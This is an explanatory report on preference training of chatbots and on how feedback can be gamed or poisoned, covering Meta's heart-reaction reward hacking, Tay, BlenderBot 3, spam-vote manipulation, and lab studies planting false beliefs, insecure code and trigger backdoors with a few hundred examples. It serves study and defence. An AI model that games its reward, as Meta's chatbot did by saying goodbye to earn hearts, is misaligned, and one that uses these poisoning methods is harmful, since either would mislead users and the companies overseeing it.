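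The two methods can also disagree about majorities. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's best model may give the less popular answer more often if the reference model strongly favoured it. At β = 1, a 70% majority for cups raises their share of answers only from 5% to 11%. The KTO paper presents this as a weakness. A company with only 20 ratings might want this much resistance, but the problem is that it would not weaken even with 20 million ratings.

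Few training runs reach the optimum that β defines. The learning rate and the number of passes determine how far the model moves toward it before training stops. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. Their default for KTO is 0.000005, ten times the usual rate for DPO at the same model size, so copying settings from one method to the other could make the update much too large or too small. Even a single pass can change the model's behavior. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) used one pass of KTO, and a few hundred planted ratings changed the model's answers even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

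### When more training makes answers worse

The discussion so far assumes that the reward accurately measures what users want. When the reward is only an estimate, optimising the model further towards it can eventually make answers worse, a problem known as over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study measuring this effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against those smaller models.

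The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how soon errors in the reward model outweigh them. More reward-model data gave a higher peak gold score and less over-optimisation afterwards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same data instead of one did not.

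Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that the gold score at any given distance from the original model was the same with or without it. The penalty acted like stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their other settings. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run would roughly quadruple the distance.

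*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but performance held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one. A β that works with one reward model may therefore be too small for another.

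Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the permitted KL should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. They treat training as a search for the best answer among many whose quality varies randomly. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of a large set is only slightly better than the best of a set half its size. The achievable gain grows like √(log M) if the limit is the amount of data, and like √KL if the limit is how far the model may move. Allowing more KL than the data support risks fitting the reward model's errors.

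Under this rule, growth is very slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, roughly doubles the KL budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest reward model, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slow growth. The trend persisted when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. As in the 2022 work, a large reward model stood in for the users. The team also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a new one, so the rule still needs testing on deployed systems.

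A KL budget also limits only the average change across prompts, so it can allow a large change on a single topic. Raising the probability of cups from 5% to 99.9% produces a KL divergence of 2.99 nats on recipe prompts. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a recipe and nothing else changes, the average is only 0.003 nats. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small budget. A company that monitors only the average could easily miss a complete reversal on a topic that few users ask about.

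### Making the step depend on uncertainty

Both RLHF and DPO maximise the estimated reward as if it were exact, even though the data are finite, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the reward of answers whose quality is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the reward to use in training is

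μ − σ²/(2β)

This makes the sample size matter, because the variance of an average falls as ratings accumulate. Suppose that grams have a known reward of 0, that cups average 1, that individual ratings of cups have a variance of 4, and that β is 0.5:

| Ratings of cups | Reward after the penalty | New probability of cups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 21% |
| 20 million | 1 | 28% |

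In the first row, two ratings in favour of cups would make cups rarer than before under pessimism, because the penalty for uncertainty is larger than the reward. Shrinkage would have left cups slightly above 5%. Pessimism suits cases where an unfamiliar answer might be harmful, but a company that used it everywhere would tend to suppress new or unusual behaviour before collecting enough ratings to judge it.

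The method also needs a good estimate of the variance, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide. The company can get an estimate by training several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and then use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of one general rule, with different assumptions about how wrong the models might be. With only five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The models can also share mistakes, so five trained on the same 20 ratings from one determined user might agree perfectly even if they are wrong.

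*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a calibrated uncertainty for each answer, so that training can give unreliable scores less weight. The reward model identified reliable scores better than competing methods on three datasets. Most of the testing on whether this improves the language model itself has not yet been done.

Another approach changes the penalty for moving away from the old model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. If rewards range from 0 to R, training with a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the ratio itself, lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about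 22,000 and 11. An answer that the old model gave once in a million times could therefore reach about 2% with the KL penalty alone, but only about 11 in a million with chi-squared added.

Their theory also says that when the company knows nothing else, β should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. A million times as much data would therefore justify a β one thousandth the size. The best value depends on quantities that nobody can observe, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that, for small errors, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/β. A company that halves β therefore needs about twice as many ratings to come equally close to the best model for the new β.

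Some researchers think the extra caution is unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that training on plain reward estimates can learn efficiently, because the KL penalty already keeps probability ratios within bounds. This is less reassuring when β is small, because the bound is looser. With a one-unit range of rewards, it is about 1.6 at β = 2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The guarantee also applies to the penalised objective, while Huang and colleagues are concerned with the true reward.

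For all these corrections, the company should use the effective sample size, not the raw number of ratings.

### Side effects on other abilities

An update about recipes can also damage skills that nobody rated, an effect known as forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned a language model on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

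They also found that models forgot less when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained on example answers, even when they did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Training on example answers can move the model much further. This suggests that rewarding the assistant when it happens to give a recipe in cups would be safer than training it to copy recipes from a cookbook.

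Other results suggest that KL can warn of forgetting but doesn't reliably predict how much will occur. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points per comparison. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), when safety-trained models were further trained on school maths problems, their safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL grew.

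Measuring KL on the old tasks gives a firmer guarantee. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard inequality to show that, for a score between 0 and 1, the average drop on an old task cannot exceed √(KL/2), where KL covers whole answers to that task's prompts. An average KL of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to 0.02 over a 200-token answer, which limits the drop to 10 percentage points. Engineers can keep this KL low by including earlier data in the training mix and penalising KL there. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same earlier data.

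### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has given the most detailed public account of these trade-offs in a live product. Because only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, Han and colleagues upsampled hearted messages to 10% of the reward model's training data. Each hearted message therefore counted about 110 times as much, relative to a message without a heart, as it would have in ordinary traffic. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a chat, so they did not represent the full range of users' needs.

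The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, though this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay. The reward model predicted hearts well. It scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

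Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, for about 10,000 steps with batches of 128. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts differed. The team tested each version live on about a million prompts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love Reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
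| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains amount to about 97 extra hearts per million prompts for the moderate version and 280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence intervals for the relative gains run from 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to a version and one user can send many prompts, so the true intervals are probably wider. After correcting for this, the 28% gain would likely still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% gain might not be.

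Helpfulness fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety violations rose slightly in both. The paper's summary is therefore too favorable in describing helpfulness and safety as maintained.

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often left a heart as a conversation ended, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version began ending conversations early, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and sometimes said goodbye on every turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, since the model raised the measured reward without giving users more of what the hearts had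 represented.

Meta used a KL penalty in all three versions but did not publish its β, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference a stronger penalty would have prevented. The team tried several reward weights and, after comparing the results, favoured the moderate version. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. The model could then still get a reward for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not in the middle of one.

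## Chatbots and filters corrupted by coordinated users

The Meta users meant no harm when their heart reactions trained a chatbot to say goodbye too often. Other groups have deliberately tried to make deployed systems misbehave, some for fun and some for money. The most famous case involves a chatbot, but the clearest examples of attacks through feedback come from email.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay was meant to learn more about language as it chatted with more people (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within hours it was posting racist tweets, including praise for Hitler. Just after midnight on March 24 the account posted a sign-off message, and Microsoft took Tay offline. eWeek put the total at over 96,000 tweets.

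In a statement printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in the blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a "critical oversight" in the company's preparations. As PCWorld pointed out, Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Microsoft never published a full technical account.

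Most outside explanations involve the phrase "repeat after me". When users gave Tay a sentence after this phrase, it would tweet the sentence back. Repeating a sentence requires no learning. Many people believed that Tay also stored the sentences and used them later, but this was never confirmed. According to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, it is unclear whether Microsoft built in the repeating function or Tay picked it up from users. Repetition can't explain all of the tweets, because some of the worst were in Tay's own words, as Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* noted.

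An offensive tweet from Tay could have come about in several ways:

- Tay repeated a sentence on command.
- Tay took its cue from the message it was answering.
- Tay reused text that it had stored from a conversation with somebody else.
- Further training on users' messages had changed the underlying model.
- The offensive language was already in the data Microsoft used before the launch.

One user could have changed what other users received only through stored text or further training. MIT Technology Review (2016) favoured the stored-text explanation. It described a system that reused users' words in both its personal replies and its tweets, and doubted that this counted as learning. Settling the question would require checking whether planted phrases appeared in replies to people who had never used them. Microsoft could have checked this in its logs, but no one can tell from a screenshot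 of one offensive exchange.

Tay is good evidence that hostile users can find a public chatbot within hours. It provides little evidence about how much ratings can change a model, because the known attacks used messages instead of ratings.

The same MIT Technology Review article listed fixes that others had suggested, such as banning certain words, not learning from any single user, and having a person check the tweets. At ten seconds per tweet, checking less than a day of tweets would have taken about 267 hours. A rule against learning from any single user would have stopped a lone troll but not a coordinated group.

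When Microsoft launched Tay, it already had a popular social chatbot, XiaoIce, which had been running since 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) reported that XiaoIce had communicated with more than 660 million users. Its developers optimised it for the expected number of turns in a conversation, which averaged 23. A few thousand trolls can hardly shift an average over that many people, whereas a single message could determine what Tay tweeted next. This may be partly why XiaoIce lasted and Tay did not, but the two chatbots also had different audiences and platforms.

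Microsoft briefly put Tay back online by accident during testing, and its tweets appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before the company took it down again. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft said it would re-release Tay once it was safe, but it launched a successor called Zo in December 2016 instead.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta expected hostile users when it launched BlenderBot 3, a public research chatbot, on August 5, 2022. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes the precautions. Users had to be adults in the United States and agree not to deliberately provoke offensive replies. They could give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and explain a thumbs-down by choosing a reason such as "off-topic" or "nonsensical". Meta also planned to filter out suspicious feedback or give it less weight.

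BlenderBot 3 still produced offensive replies in its first weekend, and Fortune (2022) recalled Tay in its coverage. Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 did not learn while people were chatting with it. Meta collected and studied the users' ratings, then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, which it presented in June 2023, ten months after the launch.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share, along with 155,000 pieces of feedback. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial, meaning that they tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. This figure is rough because it depends on an automatic safety classifier and a cutoff that the team calls relatively arbitrary. A conversation counted as adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages,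 so one flagged message was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. Their figures give no evidence that these users were working together.

People who sent hostile messages did not necessarily give hostile ratings. Xu and colleagues asked paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages, with three people judging each one:

| Chatbot messages that crowdworkers judged good | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
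| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback from the user | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| User pressed thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| User marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| User marked it off-topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Even in an adversarial conversation, a thumbs up meant that the message was about 4 percentage points more likely to be good, compared with 7 in a standard one. Complaints about off-topic replies were, if anything, slightly more reliable in adversarial conversations. A company that discarded all feedback from rude users would therefore lose many honest ratings. The table also shows that ordinary feedback is noisy, since crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 44% of the messages that users in standard conversations had marked inappropriate.

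Xu and colleagues tried several ways of learning from the data on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. One was to train it to imitate users' messages, which is roughly what many people assume Tay did. After this training, the share of its replies that a reward model rated good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. One likely reason is that the users wrote worse messages than the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 66% of human messages good, against 83% of the chatbot's. The test also used only the chatbot's side of the conversation, which may have disadvantaged the imitation method.

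Using feedback to tell good replies from bad ones worked much better. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' ratings, crowdworkers' labels and existing safety data, then used it to encourage good replies and discourage bad ones. The share of good replies rose to 90.4%, but the chatbot's safety score in the most hostile test conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The safety score rose to 99.6% only after the team added training examples in which the chatbot politely changed the subject when a conversation turned unsafe, along with examples that discouraged it from doing so in ordinary conversations.

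Filtering out unreliable raters helped less than one might expect. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) had found in an experiment that the error rate under standard training rose from 4% to 31% when half the people supplying labels were trolls. On the real BlenderBot data, removing users whose ratings often disagreed with a model's predictions raised the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' labels instead gave 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels, though this comparison is biased in their favor because crowdworkers also supplied the test answers. The small gain from filtering fits the other evidence that most of BlenderBot's hostile users were not trying to corrupt its ratings.

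### Spam filters

Spammers have a much stronger motive to corrupt ratings than bored BlenderBot users do, and they were doing it years before Tay. Email providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and use these clicks to improve their filters.

In *The War Against Spam*, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain how this worked at Gmail. The system combined the clicks with automatic classification to compute a reputation for each sender, and it immediately treated mail from senders with a very low reputation as spam. Spam campaigns can change by the hour, so the engineers wanted learning methods that could adapt quickly to a fairly small number of examples. Such methods are also easier to mislead, because an attacker needs fewer false clicks. Spammers could also get accounts easily. They created thousands with software and had people solve the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles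 meant to keep software out.

"Not spam" clicks are particularly easy for spammers to manipulate. Taylor and colleagues note that many users rarely check their spam folders, so few honest users mark a message there as "not spam" or deliberately leave it there. A spammer who controls some of the receiving accounts may therefore supply most of the "not spam" clicks on a message.

In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others, alleging an attack of this kind on Hotmail. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) says the defendants allegedly opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to the complaint, as reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders. If they had two million accounts, each needed to move only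 one message every ten days, so no single account would have looked unusual.

The clicks then misled people at Microsoft as well as the filter, the company alleged. It said an associate of Mizhen contacted it, cited the statistics as proof that users wanted the mail, and persuaded it to unblock the messages. These are one side's allegations, but Microsoft had little to gain from inventing the part in which it was fooled. Human review offers little protection if the reviewers rely on the same corrupted ratings.

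Spammers later used bots to vote "not spam" from accounts they had broken into, so they did not need to open accounts or hire anyone. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found this practice in four months of votes at a large webmail provider. The false votes let the spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. A new detection method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, nearly ten times as many as earlier methods of the same type could find. These accounts are hard to spot because they belong to real people and may have years of normal use behind them.

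In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reported at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam", but does not say whether any of these attempts worked. Gmail's filter had some protection because it combined several classifiers with sender reputations, and false reports would have had to get past all of them.

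Attackers can also use feedback to harm someone else. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. A group of users could similarly press thumbs-down on a chatbot's accurate answers about a company or politician they dislike.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What users could send | How quickly it took effect | How many people it took | What stopped it |
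| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 | Messages | Within a day | Unknown | Microsoft took Tay offline |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Messages, thumbs and reasons | No live effect; training took place before a later version | About 30% of participants were adversarial | Delay, filtering, paid reviewers and added safety examples |
| Hotmail, 2010 (alleged) | "Not spam" clicks | After Microsoft agreed to unblock the mail | Hired workers with millions of accounts | Microsoft blocked the spam it had identified and sued |
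| Webmail provider, 2011 | "Not spam" votes | Unknown | Up to 1.1 million hijacked accounts | Earlier methods missed most of it |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | "Not spam" reports | Unknown whether it had any | Unknown | Unknown; Gmail combined several classifiers |

For the chatbots, the time available for review mattered most. Tay's worst output reached the public before anyone at Microsoft could check it, while Meta had months to discover that 30% of its participants were adversarial. But waiting doesn't help if nobody can recognise the bad feedback, and hijacked email accounts could have kept voting for months without anyone noticing.

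The cases are less useful for estimating how many people an attack takes, because the email figures count accounts, and one person with the right software can control thousands. Providers also had millions of honest users, so an attack on a small product, or on a topic few people ask about, would presumably need far fewer accounts.

### Attacks that never become incidents

Public reports are a biased sample of attacks because they favor those that are easy to notice. Tay became famous because its tweets were public and obviously offensive. Chatbot conversations are usually private, and a planted preference for one brand of blood-pressure monitor would look like ordinary advice. Ramachandran and colleagues needed months of voting records to find the hijacked email accounts, and AI companies rarely share comparable records with outsiders. A successful attack on a chatbot's ratings could go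 unnoticed for a long time.

Failed attacks rarely become public either, because companies have little reason to announce them. Without a count of failures and undetected successes, nobody can use these incidents to estimate how often such attacks work.

There appear to be no public reports from 2025 or 2026 of coordinated users corrupting a deployed language model by rating its answers. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved no attackers. Companies may be filtering feedback well, attackers may have found easier methods, or attacks may have gone unnoticed. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such an attack would be difficult, since Hilel and colleagues needed only a few hundred planted ratings to change a model's answers in the laboratory.

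## Experiments with poisoned feedback

Laboratory experiments give the best available evidence on whether users could corrupt a chatbot through the ratings they give it. Researchers add dishonest ratings to a training set, train a model on that set and test how the model's answers change.

The results seem to conflict on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned ratings or on their share of the data. Suppose one person gives an assistant 300 dishonest ratings while everyone else gives 3 million honest ones. The poisoned share is only 0.01%, but if 300 ratings are enough regardless of how many honest ones there are, a large user base offers no protection.

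### What the attacker can do

The experiments also differ in how much power they give the attacker:

- A **data writer** adds complete training examples, including the model's supposed answers. This could be a dishonest contractor, or someone who publishes web pages that a company later trains on.
- A **label flipper** changes which of two answers counts as better, but cannot write either of them. A dishonest paid annotator has this power.
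- An **ordinary user** chats with the model and rates its replies. The user writes the prompts, but the model writes the answers.

Early studies of poisoned preference data mostly tested attackers who write new data or flip labels. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added new pairs of answers to the training data. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), *PoisonBench* (2024) found that even small amounts of poisoned preference data could make models mention a chosen brand or politician. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found that DPO was easier to poison than PPO.

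These studies showed that poisoning can work, but they provide little evidence on whether its success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier work on this stage of training often reported only a percentage and did not test what happens as the amount of clean data changes.

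### Changing a model with chats and thumbs

Hilel and colleagues tested the ordinary user, who has the least power of the three. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset on unrelated topics. One aim was to make the model believe in an invented African animal called a wag. After training, the team asked the model to choose between a statement that treated the wag as real and one that did not:

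| Who supplied the 200 poisoned examples | How often the model chose the false statement |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody (before training) | 5% |
| Ordinary user, basic attack | 51% |
| Ordinary user, with the target question included in the rated chats | 65% |
| Data writer | 97% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely moved. It went from 63.2% to 62.9% after the data writer's attack and stayed around 60% after the ordinary user's. A company that ran only general tests before release would probably miss the change.

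The 51% is about what random choice would produce, so the basic attack stopped the model from rejecting the wag but did not make it favour the wag. The 65% does indicate a preference for the false statement, though a much weaker one than the data writer achieved.

The 2026 version of the study added open-ended questions, which better reflect what a chatbot's users would see. The model poisoned by the data writer gave the false answer 93% of the time when asked what a wag is, with no options to choose from. The ordinary user's attack did not work on open-ended questions with similar numbers of poisoned examples, either for invented animals or for fake financial news. It failed even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the answers were false.

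Insecure code was much easier to plant. With the original 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model wrote code that turned off a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended coding answers. The check confirms that a program is connected to the genuine website. Without it, an attacker could intercept the data. The code still runs normally, so a programmer in a hurry might not notice that the check is off.

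The team also repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO. The effects look considerably weaker than KTO's, though the team called them comparable. The false answer appeared in 5% of open-ended replies. The forced-choice figure was 11%, but it is unclear from the wording whether that is the final rate or the increase.

### Why one upvote affects other conversations

Training can reward only answers that the model gives, so the attack relies on conversations in which the model might give either a true or a false answer. The user upvotes the false answers.

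A simplified case with only two possible answers shows why the attack works best when the model is about equally likely to give the true or the false one. If the false answer has probability p, an upvote raises it in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already nearly certain has little room to rise. The user can upvote the false answer only when it appears, which happens with probability p, so the average increase per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

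All conversations share the same weights, so the change can then spread from the attacker's conversations to ordinary questions about wags. It spreads further when the two have more in common, which may be why including the target question raised the result from 51% to 65%.

Starting probabilities may also explain why code was easier to poison than facts. The stronger attack multiplied the odds of the false statement relative to the true one by about 35. If the same factor applied to open-ended answers, a coding habit that the model already showed 4% of the time would rise to 59%. A claim that the model made unprompted once in 100,000 answers would still appear only about once in 2,900, too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. Hilel and colleagues similarly suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to overturn facts it has learned.

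An attacker may be able to get current models to produce the false answer. When the team tried its approach on GPT-5, the model gave the planted answer in 43% of trials, close to the even split the attack needs. The team did not train GPT-5 on the results, so the test shows only that an attacker could obtain answers to upvote.

### One user among millions

Hilel and colleagues state in their ICLR 2026 abstract that a single user can cause lasting changes for everyone. Their experiments support this for a small training set, but a large company would have far more ratings from honest users.

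The team did test some dilution. Using forced-choice questions about fake financial news, they varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings:

| Ordinary ratings | False headline chosen without poisoning | False headline chosen with 1,000 poisoned ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | About 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Adding honest ratings cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, but it only reduced the attack's effect from about 58 percentage points to 41. This suggests that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, as the team also concluded.

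There is some doubt about how many poisoned ratings produced the 73%. The 2025 version of the paper gives a ratio of one poisoned rating to ten ordinary ones, as in the table, but the text of the 2026 version gives one to 100. That would mean only 100 poisoned ratings, a tenth as many, had the same effect.

Even if the table is right, a company cannot use it to predict what would happen with 3 million ordinary ratings. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 is a fivefold increase, and reaching 3 million takes about three and a half more fivefold increases. If each increase lowers the effect by another 17 points, the effect disappears at around 500,000 ratings. If each instead removes 29% of the remaining effect, about 12 points are left at 3 million. The decline could also level off, leaving most of the 41 points. All three patterns fit the two rows of the table, and they assume 1,000 poisoned ratings,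 whereas the user in the example gave 300.

Spreading out the poisoned ratings could also change how they affect training. In the wag experiment, each training step used 33 examples, about three of them poisoned. At one poisoned rating in 10,000, a batch of that size would include one about every 300 steps, and the training in between could undo its effect. Larger batches would include poisoned ratings more often, but each would have less weight.

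If the company trains on a random 100,000 of its 3 million ratings, it will use only about 10 of the attacker's 300. But a product with 3 million messages may have far fewer ratings. At Meta's rate of about one heart per thousand messages, it would have 3,000 genuine hearts, and 300 planted ones would make up 9% of the total, close to the share in the second row of the table.

The attack would probably be harder in a real product than in these experiments. The team did not filter the ratings, but a company might notice hundreds of similar conversations from one account. The ordinary ratings were also unrelated to the planted claims, whereas some honest users of a real product would ask about the stock market and downvote invented news.

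Whether a larger model would be safer is less clear. The team got its main results from Zephyr-7B and checked them on a second 7-billion-parameter model. The strongest models of 2026 differ from both in many ways besides size.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text.

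The attacker wrote training documents to try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. Planting 100 documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

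The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in clean data would require only about five more poisoned examples. The team cautions that such formulas are sensitive to the choice of data, so extending this one to millions of examples would be risky.

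The learning rate made a much bigger difference than the amount of clean data. When the team cut it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. Making smaller updates therefore makes this kind of attack harder, though the model will learn more slowly from honest users.

The content of the clean data also mattered. After poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team trained it on examples in which it answered German questions in English. About 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In another experiment, with a Llama model and a different backdoor, about 100,000 ordinary examples reduced the success rate to nearly zero. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a small amount of relevant data can be as effective as a very large amount of unrelated data.

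These results do not show that 250 dishonest ratings could corrupt a chatbot. The attacker wrote every word of the poisoned examples, and the wag experiment shows how much that helps. A secret trigger also makes the attack easier, because honest data almost never contain it and so do not counteract the backdoor. By contrast, someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers about a well-known company has to compete with everything honest users say about it.

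### Flipping labels

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested label flipping on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some prompts and swapped their labels, so that the harmful answer counted as better than the safe one. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present.

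The attack's success depended heavily on the training method. On the smallest model, flipping 2% of the pairs was enough for the attack to succeed completely with DPO. With a reward model and PPO, flipping 5% had no meaningful effect. This is encouraging for companies that use reward models, as Meta did with its heart reactions, and means that experiments with KTO or DPO may overstate the danger to them.

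But attacks that fail separately can succeed when combined. Sanderson and colleagues first planted a backdoor by rewriting 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Honest preference training then appeared to remove the backdoor, as its success rate fell close to zero. When they also flipped 5% of the reward model's labels, the backdoor came back. With DPO, rewriting about 22 refusal examples and flipping 1% of the pairs gave a success rate near 100%. A company that tests each stage of training separately could therefore conclude that neither has a serious problem.

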